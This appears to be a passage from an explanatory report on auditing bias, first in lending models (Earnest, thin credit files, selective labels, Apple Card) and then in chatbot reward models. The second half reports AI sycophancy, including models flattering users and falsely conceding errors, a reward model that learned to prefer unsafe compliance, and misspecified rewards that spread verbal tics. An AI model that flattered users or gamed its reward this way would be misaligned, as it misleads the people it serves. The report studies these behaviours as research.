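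People wrote the immigration rule, so it did not come from the model's training. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card, which gives permanent residence in the United States. It did so before they submitted a full application and without assessing whether they could repay. The office alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin. An investigator could find the rule by reading Earnest's policies, and improving the model would not have removed it. Because the rule kept these applicants from getting loans, a later model could not learn from Earnest's loan records how such applicants repay.

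The reasons a lender gives for a rejection can also mislead an investigator. When Earnest's staff rejected an applicant, they chose the reasons from a menu. According to the office, versions of that menu left out educational variables that the models used, so staff sometimes picked a different reason.

Earnest agreed to:

- stop using the Cohort Default Rate and school rank as inputs
- end the automatic rejection of applicants without a green card, and make sure that no model reproduces it
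- test its models and automatic-rejection rules every year for compliance with fair-lending law, with extra tests after events such as a model update
- keep an inventory of its models, including their training data and the dates when it used them
- record the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and the price for each application, and any later default
- train and monitor staff who use their own judgement
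- use interpretable models, and give rejected applicants specific and accurate reasons
- set up an internal oversight team, where employees can report concerns about bias without repercussions
- send the Attorney General a compliance report, followed by annual reports for three years.

The application records would let an investigator test for proxy targets and inputs, although only among people who received loans.

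### Thin credit files

A lender can choose the right target and sensible inputs and still know too little about some applicants. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this problem in the US mortgage market using the credit reports of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. They measured the accuracy of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who defaults has a worse score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 7% lower for applicants from ethnic minorities than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

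The score might have fitted these groups badly because the law bars it from using race and because these groups make up a small part of the data. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, 22.9% of them from minorities, with up to 219 facts from each credit report. In one test they trained a separate model for each group, and in another they re-weighted the data so that both groups counted equally. Neither change narrowed the gap meaningfully, whether they used a simple logistic regression or more flexible methods.

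Credit scores had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file by amount of data, past defaults and whether the person had a mortgage. The AUC gap between minority and other applicants was 0.054, and 46% of it (0.025) arose because minority applicants more often had the less informative types of file. For the gap by income, the share was 53%.

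That leaves about half of the gap unexplained, concentrated among people with no past default. Some of them may have defaulted with lenders that do not report to the main credit bureaus, but adding data on payday loans (small, expensive short-term loans) did not narrow the gap. Another possible explanation is that poorer and minority borrowers have less stable incomes, which would make their defaults harder to predict from any file. If so, fuller records would help less than the AUC gap suggests, because the problem does not come from the records.

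Less accurate scores lead to more rejections when the average applicant falls below the lender's cutoff. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender combines an applicant's score *s* with the average creditworthiness μ of similar applicants. If the score is its only information, its estimate is:

*w* *s* + (1 − *w*) μ, where *w* = *h*ₛ / (*h*ₛ + *h*₀)

Here *h*ₛ is the precision of the score, which is 1 divided by the variance of its noise, and *h*₀ is 1 divided by the variance of creditworthiness among those applicants. Suppose the average is 50, the cutoff is 60 and an applicant scores 70. If the score is precise enough for *w* to be 0.8, the estimate is 66 and the lender approves the loan. If *w* is 0.4, the estimate is 58 and the lender rejects the same applicant.

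Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times that of the noise in other applicants' scores. When they simulated a market in which the scores were equally precise, approvals of minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points from about 35%, closing roughly half of the gap with other applicants. The paper's abstract says the gap shrinks by about half for disadvantaged groups in general, but approvals of low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 points. The simulation assumes that lenders compete perfectly and that applicants' underlying risk stays the same, so these figures are estimates of what better information could achieve.

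Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, dispute the claim that better models cannot solve the problem. They trained a more flexible model on data from another credit bureau, Experian, and compared it with a widely used credit score. Their model's AUC averaged about 91%, against 85% for the score, and its advantage was largest for young, low-income and minority borrowers. They attribute this to its better handling of thin files and files with past defaults.

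The two results are easier to reconcile than the papers suggest. Blattner and Nelson's models were only about as accurate as the commercial score, so their tests show that separate models and re-weighting do not help much, but they do not rule out a better method. Albanesi and Vamossy show that a better method can help disadvantaged groups, though it may still leave thin files less informative than full ones. They also studied borrowers in general rather than mortgage applicants, and their data did not include individuals' race. A lender with inaccurate scores for some group should therefore try a better model before concluding that its records are the cause.

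Thin files may also matter less outside the mortgage market. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. By age 30, 94% of Black Americans had a credit file, and they had an average of 10 accounts, compared with 11 for white Americans. Average scores still differed by about 97 points at that age, mainly because of missed payments, most often on phone, television and utility bills. This explanation for the gap in average scores is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's explanation of why scores are less accurate for some groups.

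### Outcomes known only for approved applicants

Even a lender with full files on every applicant learns only how the people it approved repay. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. In 2012 the American online lender LendingClub issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications, according to figures in *Hidden Tails* (2026). Of those loans, 8,644 (16%) defaulted. If LendingClub had approved everyone, the default rate could in principle have been anywhere from 2%, if every rejected applicant had repaid, to 89%, if none had.

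The missing outcomes do the most damage when a lender chose its borrowers using information its model lacks. In an invented example, a loan officer interviews 100 applicants with thin files and 100 with long ones. She approves thin-file applicants only if they convince her that they have savings, which nobody records.

| Invented figures | Thin files | Long files |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 20 | 80 |
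| Defaults among those approved | 2 (10%) | 12 (15%) |
| Rejected | 80 | 20 |
| Rejected applicants who would have defaulted | 32 (40%) | 10 (50%) |
| Default rate if she had approved everyone | 34% | 22% |

A model trained on her loans will predict lower risk for people with thin files, although they are riskier overall. If the lender replaces her with the model and approves everyone with a predicted risk below 12%, it will lend to all 100 thin-file applicants, and 34 of them will default. The same mechanism produces the bias reversal in Rambachan and Roth's work on hiring.

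In general, if *a* is the share of applicants with inputs *x* whom the lender approved, then:

E[*Y* | *x*] = *a* E[*Y* | *x*, approved] + (1 − *a*) E[*Y* | *x*, rejected]

The lender can calculate *a* and the average for approved applicants from its records, but not the average for rejected ones. Testing the model on more of the officer's loans does not help, because those loans also went only to approved applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit models on approved applicants gives wrong estimates of their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. A difference in approval rates is easier to measure because it does not depend on repayment.

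The opposite mistake can last much longer. If a lender wrongly believes that some group is too risky, it rejects them all and never sees the repayments that would prove it wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom turn out well. Each time its overseers retrain it on the people it accepted, its rule moves towards the most extreme version possible, because the data contain no cases that count against it.

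### What lenders do about the missing outcomes

The simplest remedy is to assume that rejected applicants would have repaid like approved ones with the same recorded inputs. This would be reasonable if a computer had made all the earlier decisions from those inputs alone and had approved some applicants of every type. The assumption fails in the example because the officer also used what she learned about savings. *Hidden Tails* describes a further problem with LendingClub's data. They show the amount requested for rejected applicants but the amount lent for approved ones, which was sometimes less than the applicant had requested. Two applicants with identical records may therefore have asked for different amounts.

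Lenders also use *reject inference*, methods that estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, usually from data on approved ones. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites 2004 tests by Crook and Banasik, who found that the assumptions behind one such method hold only under narrow conditions. *AI-BAAM* (2025) used a model trained on approved applicants to score 264 rejected applicants for small-business loans in Malaysia. None scored as low-risk, which the paper took as a sign that the rejections were not arbitrary. The result shows that the model's scores match the earlier decisions, but nobody knows whether those businesses would have repaid.

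A more ambitious statistical method requires a characteristic that predicts repayment but did not affect approval, after controlling for the other inputs and repayment itself. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, explains that lenders rarely have one because a lender trying to avoid defaults will use any characteristic it knows predicts them. Bücker found no suitable characteristic in a published credit-scoring study or in a second, much larger application.

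Outside evidence is more useful. Blattner and Nelson checked whether rejected mortgage applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the next two years. More than 90% of applicants had another loan. The method assumes that people who fall behind on a credit card would also tend to fall behind on a mortgage, which was broadly true among approved applicants. It works least well for people with no other loans, who also have the thinnest credit files.

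They also used a natural experiment. American regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. If a bank makes 10 extra loans and has 3 extra defaults, the default rate among borrowers it would otherwise have rejected is about 30%. In the real data, the rate for such borrowers was similar for minorities (6.9%) and others (6.3%), so there was little sign that banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard. The method assumes that examinations affect defaults only by making banks more lenient, and it can't estimate default rates for applicants whom banks would reject even just before an examination.

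The most reliable remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the lender would normally reject. In the invented example, if the lender approved 20 of the 80 rejected thin-file applicants at random, about 8 would default, but the model would predict 2. Each default costs money, so a lender might limit the test to small loans, although people may repay small loans more reliably than large ones.

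### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued, was 20 times his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference, and many people concluded that the card's algorithm discriminated against women.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and found no unlawful discrimination (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). Its regression analysis of data from nearly 400,000 applicants in the state showed that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Goldman Sachs could also explain its decision for each person who had complained to the department, using lawful factors such as income, debt and missed payments.

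Many of the couples who complained had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, but their credit files often differed, for example when only one of them was named on the mortgage. The regulator did criticise the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. Customers had to wait six months to appeal against their limits, until the bank removed the waiting period. The law required the bank to explain rejections but not low limits.

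The regression is good evidence that the bank did not treat women differently from men with the same credit records. It could not show whether those records predicted repayment equally well for men and women. If a wife has always paid half of a mortgage in her husband's name, those payments are missing from her file, and comparing people with equivalent files will not reveal the problem. Checking for it would have required repayment data, but the applications came from the card's first three months, before most defaults could have occurred.

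The regulator warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination. It gave the example of payday lenders, which typically do not report repaid loans, although unpaid ones often appear in credit reports. Repaying a payday loan therefore usually does not improve a borrower's credit record, even though failing to repay can damage it.

Adding new data does not always help. Goldman Sachs tried assessing some applicants with little or no credit history using records of their purchases from Apple, but ended the trial after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

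### Inputs that are predictive and unequal

Some of the inputs that critics object to do predict repayment. One view is that a lender that uses them is measuring risk correctly, and the unequal results reflect inequality elsewhere. American courts have accepted creditworthiness as a justification for lending practices that affect groups unequally, according to Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*. Their audit shows that removing a characteristic from a model can also produce unequal treatment.

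They studied 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. The platform's model excluded race and sex, as the law requires. If the platform had priced every loan according to its risk, loans to each group should have been about equally profitable. But loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to women returned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. Women were therefore paying too much for their level of risk and Black borrowers too little. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but this could not explain the gaps, because its targets for Black and male borrowers were among the highest.

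The platform did not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same inputs. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. Adding estimates of race and sex corrected both errors but hardly improved the model's ability to rank borrowers by risk (the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667). With the corrected model, approvals would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 for women. The law does not allow lenders to use a model that includes these estimates. The audit covers only people who received loans, so it cannot show whether the platform wrongly rejected anyone.

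Bakker and colleagues found a similar pattern in credit scores. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black Americans and 47% of white Americans fell seriously behind on a payment in the next four years. By this measure, the scores are too generous to Black Americans. But among people with the same later repayment record, Black Americans had lower scores, which suggests the scores are too harsh on them. An earlier version of the paper states that different definitions of bias give opposite results.

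To see how both can be true, suppose a lender gives a low score to anyone who has missed a phone bill and a high score to everyone else, with 100 people in each group.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with low scores | 60 | 30 |
| Default rate among people with low scores | 60% | 50% |
| Default rate among people with high scores | 20% | 10% |
| People who would repay | 56 | 78 |
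| Share of those people who have low scores | 43% | 19% |

At either score, people in group A default more often than people in group B, so the lender underestimates group A's risk. Yet people in group A who would repay are more than twice as likely to have a low score as people in group B who would repay. Raising group A's predicted risk would correct the underestimate but widen this gap. The lender will see the underestimate as a flaw if it wants accurate prices, and the gap as a flaw if it wants reliable borrowers to have an equal chance of a loan. It can't determine from the data which goal it should have.

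A lender can use repayment records to determine whether an input predicts repayment, and a lender that has never checked cannot defend the input as predictive. The check needs care because a lender's own prices can make its predictions come true. If it charges people more because of the college they attended, their loans become harder to repay and more of them may default. Comparing borrowers from different colleges who paid the same interest rate and were otherwise alike would reduce this problem.

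## Reading rater preferences from reward models and chatbot habits

Chatbot developers usually record which answer a rater preferred, not whether the answer turned out well for the person who asked, so they have no outcome like a loan repayment to train on. A reward model trained on those preferences models human decisions, like Dawes's formula for the admissions committee, so an investigator can use it to learn what the raters rewarded. A chatbot's habits are less direct evidence, because its developer trains it on several signals at once and training can turn a slight tendency among raters into a strong one in the chatbot.

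### From a slight habit to a strong one

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two responses to the same request, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

When the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices raters made.

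Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good answers in which one answer opens with a compliment, and they choose that answer 55% of the time. The formula then gives the compliment a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Someone reading the votes would probably not notice such a small effect.

The developer next trains the chatbot to earn high scores, normally with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process, which is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If π₀(*y*) is the original probability of a response *y*, the ideal result of training is:

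π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) *e*^(β*r*(*y*))

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of a compliment by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. If the chatbot originally opened 20% of its answers with a compliment, the result is:

| Training pressure (β) | Answers that open with a compliment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters' habit is the same in every row, so an investigator can't work out how strong it was from the chatbot alone.

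Some developers instead have the chatbot write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. With 16 equally good answers, at least one will contain a compliment 97% of the time, and an answer with a compliment will then score highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so the result would be the same if raters chose compliments only 51% of the time. Real answers also differ in quality, so a better answer without a compliment will often outscore one that gets a small bonus for its compliment.

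Shapira and colleagues recommend looking for the bias in the reward. For questions that contain a false belief, an investigator can compare the average scores of answers that agree with the belief and answers that correct it. In their experiments, the agreeing answers scored higher on many questions, and this gap predicted whether training would make a model more agreeable.

### OpenAI's goblins

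OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward led the company's models to start mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, but it makes a good case study because the words are easy to count and OpenAI could inspect its own rewards, which outsiders can rarely do.

The investigation began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The timing suggested that the new model was responsible, but the increases didn't look alarming and OpenAI did not pursue the cause.

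A bigger rise followed with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI broke down the mentions by the personality that users had selected for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. A fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly across personalities. The difference was partly due to the instructions for the "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to use language playfully and enjoy the strangeness of the world.

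To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. Codex compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing outputs within a task was important because fantasy stories might otherwise have produced both more goblins and higher scores.

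This did not explain the goblins in other styles, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. It had also reused some of its models' outputs as example answers for later training. Among the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

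OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

There is good evidence that the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned creatures, but weaker evidence that the mentions caused the higher scores. An output that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same outputs and scoring them again, but it doesn't report doing so, or training a copy of the model without the reward. Creature mentions fell after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, but removing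 its instructions would have reduced them even if the reward had played no part.

The continued rise in GPT-5.5 also has more than one possible cause. The reused examples could explain it, and so could the Nerdy reward if OpenAI was still using that reward when the model's training began. The account doesn't distinguish between these causes.

The goblin tic also doesn't show that some group of raters likes goblins, because OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from people's votes, from a model applying written criteria or from something else. The reward was misspecified, since OpenAI wanted a playful style but also rewarded a verbal tic. The tic's spread to other styles was a separate fault in how the model generalised, related to the broad misbehaviour that narrow training faults can cause but trivial by comparison.

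### Flattery in the votes

Flattery is harder to count than mentions of goblins, and it does more damage. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. Examples include agreeing with a false claim or dropping a correct answer when challenged. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

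The team then looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices left out of its training data, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same dataset. The features therefore covered most of what that reward model learned from the choices.

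No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. These effects are about the size of the invented habit with compliments, so training could magnify them. The outcome would depend on whether it magnified the preference for matching beliefs more than the preference for truthfulness.

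Sharma and colleagues tested this with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. As they selected more strongly for high scores, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation before scoring it, the same reward model picked out more truthful responses. The reward model therefore contained information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

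### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believed that this reward and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

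An invented example shows how that can happen without any change in the users. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on users' clicks. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering answer ends up 0.06 behind. If the developer raises that share to 40%, it ends up 0.08 ahead, and training now pushes the model toward flattery.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before the launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. That trial could not have exposed the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the clicks. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI followed the users' verdict over the testers' and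 later said this was the wrong call.

The votes were probably an accurate record of what users enjoyed, and the flaw was in how OpenAI used them. How much they contributed is less certain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update also changed the model's use of memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI could have measured the new reward's share of the effect by retraining the model without it, but its account does not mention an attempt.

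### How much of the flattery comes from raters

A regression that doesn't separate flattery from agreement with users who are right will exaggerate how much raters favor flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The model's judgments matched those of human experts on about 92% of test cases.

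The Meta team compared HH-RLHF with two other datasets. One consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and choose between two models' answers. The other is Community Alignment, for which raters in five countries compared answers that reflected different values. The figures below are the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

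| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

On moral questions, Arena's visitors heavily rewarded agreement with the user, even when the user was wrong. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers rewarded such agreement much less, and the Community Alignment raters slightly preferred responses that corrected the user. This may be because Arena's visitors were judging answers to their own questions, but the datasets also differ in their responses and instructions. Even a dataset that rewards agreement only when the user is right could train a reward model to favor agreement when the user is wrong, if the model cannot distinguish valid claims from invalid ones.

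Bhattacharjee and colleagues also produced sycophancy without any human votes. They trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge whose written criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The rate at which it endorsed claims it should have challenged was 2.95 percentage points higher than for models trained with criteria that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. Putting a matching profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. An investigator should therefore test a chatbot with its memory of the user switched off before blaming its raters.

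In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that most sycophancy arises before preference training begins. They studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The models learned first to continue text, then from example answers, and finally from preferences. On three tests of sycophancy, the copies made just before preference training scored at least 92% as high as those made just after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

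The effect of a reward depends on how the model behaved beforehand, so a small rise does not prove that the preference data were neutral. In the example with compliments, a β of 5 raised the share from 20% to 41%. If the model had already complimented users in 92% of its answers, the same reward would have raised the share only to 97%. One of the models scored 92% on agreement with users' opinions before preference training, which left little room for an increase. But a high starting score can't explain the four comparisons in which the score fell.

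Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame than raters' tastes. But they also note that many of the example answers were written by larger models that had themselves been through preference training. Some raters' liking for flattery may therefore have reached the small models through those answers, just as the goblins reached GPT-5.5 through reused outputs.

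### Finding preferences nobody thought to look for

Sharma and colleagues chose their 23 features in advance, so they could not have discovered a taste for goblins. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features itself. It splits each record in a preference dataset into a prompt *p*, two responses A and B, and a label *y* for the rater's choice. The probability of any record is then:

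Pr(*p*, A, B, *y*) = Pr(*p*) × Pr(A, B | *p*) × Pr(*y* | A, B, *p*)

Raters' votes can reveal preferences only about features that differ between the responses. If both responses are always bulleted lists, the votes can't show whether raters like lists. Movva and colleagues therefore look first at how the responses differ, then at which differences predict the votes.

1. They convert each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one from the other. The result captures how the two responses differ, but nobody can read it.
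2. They train a *sparse autoencoder* on these differences. This is a small network that must reconstruct each difference from a few active features. It has 32 features for each dataset and uses about four per pair, which encourages each feature to represent one recognisable contrast. The labels play no part in this step.
3. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the contrast, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the description does not fit them.
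4. For each feature they fit a logistic regression, Pr(A preferred) = σ(*a* + *bz* + *cℓ*). Here *z* is the strength of the feature, *ℓ* is the difference in word count and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The weight *b* shows how much the feature matters after allowing for length, which raters often reward for its own sake.

The researchers applied this method to seven datasets. On average, the features achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. Raters had also given reasons in writing, which the method did not use, and 60.4% of those explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct, so the method is poorly suited to detecting a preference for accuracy, and the team left out questions with objectively right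 answers.

Format mattered in most of the datasets. Headings, lists and bold type raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points in Arena, and using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points in Community Alignment. The datasets conflicted on other preferences. Flippant jokes helped a response in Arena and on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF, so a developer who combines these datasets, as many do, is training on contradictory votes.

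The strongest preference in Arena was against refusals, which had a 31-point lower win rate. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response had typically refused a harmful request and the other had complied, and visitors overwhelmingly voted for the one that complied. A reward model trained on Arena's votes learned to prefer unsafe answers, scoring 8.9% on the safety part of a standard test where guessing would score 25%. The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest and trained again. The safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the rest of the test. Only the labels had changed, which is strong evidence that those votes caused much of the problem. However, the score was still below half, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with the repaired reward model.

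In Community Alignment, responses that stressed sustainability had a 34-point lower win rate. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the raters had sensibly marked down answers that strayed from the question. This preference is easy to misread as indifference to the environment, but three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on the data could still learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, because the data contain few cases in which it was relevant. That error would come from the data's coverage rather than from the raters' judgement.

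### Stating preferences in words

A list of features is not yet a rule that a rater or manager could discuss. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge responses. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) instead infer the principles from the judgements. A language model reads pairs of responses with the rater's choice and proposes rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar rules, keeps one from each group and tests how often each rule matches the rater's choices. The rules that match most often become the constitution.

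The researchers used this to search for biases in about 13,000 votes. The rule "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the votes it applied to in Arena and 58% in PRISM, a dataset on values and controversial topics. A preference for numbered lists matched 72% of the relevant votes in PRISM. Arena's visitors tended to reject answers that put neutrality ahead of information, while PRISM's raters tended to choose them.

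Inverse Constitutional AI can work with very little data. Findeis and colleagues produced constitutions for two groups of PRISM raters from 30 and 80 votes, and these suggested that one group preferred concise answers and the other more detailed ones. They had too few votes to set any aside for testing the rules. They also warn that very different constitutions can explain the same votes equally well, and that a rule that fits the votes may not be the one the raters used.

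Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, including Arena voters' dislike of refusals, which Inverse Constitutional AI had missed. This is probably because a language model asked to explain a vote will suggest the kind of reason people usually give. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 Arena votes and found that 21 categories covered over 89% of the distinct preferences it named. The most common were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, which are all respectable reasons. But a vote for a longer answer could be described as a preference for either thoroughness or wordiness, and we can't tell from the vote which description is fairer.

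The people who made the choices can help settle this. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a method that turns a model's estimates of a person's preferences into sentences that the person can correct. In two experiments with about 450 people each, participants made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. In one version, they could also confirm or delete statements about what they valued. This improved predictions of their other choices by 4.5 percentage points for the dilemmas but did not improve them for the films. Participants in the film experiment still preferred the summaries that included their corrections, so a rater's approval of a description is only weak evidence that it is accurate. The method may also suit chatbot answers less well, because the named preferences captured 6% of the variation between them, compared with around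 15% for dilemmas and films.

### Leanings that the raters never had

All of these methods examine votes. An investigator who has only the reward model faces another problem. Developers build reward models from language models that have already learned from an enormous amount of text, and the reward model keeps some of the original model's leanings.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". In one pair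 of models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version. The original Llama and Gemma language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on both Llama and Gemma, using the same votes and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 votes, and a third model family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. One-word answers are an artificial test, but the comparison is clean because the scores differed even though the raters were the same.

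Shapira and colleagues call a systematic tilt in a reward model a "statistical footprint" of the feedback. These results show that the tilt can also come from the language model that the reward model was built from. To tell which, an investigator can train a second reward model on the same votes from a different starting model. A preference that appears in only one reward model probably did not come from the raters. One that appears in both is better evidence about the raters, but not conclusive, because language models are trained on much the same text. If the developer will share the votes, examining them directly is the best check.

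### Which preferences are flaws

An investigator who has traced a preference to the raters' votes can interpret it in three main ways. The raters may have made mistakes, they may disagree with one another, or they may really hold the preference, even though the overseers don't want it in their model.

A mistake is a choice that the rater would take back. Someone in a hurry might pick a confident answer without noticing that it is false. To check whether a choice was a mistake, researchers can give the same rater more time or the relevant facts and ask again. A rater's condition can also affect their choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats shifts in a rater's state as a source of bias separate from any liking for flattery, and proposes an audit to detect them. A simple version of the audit would show raters some of the same pairs at different times and check whether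 their choices change.

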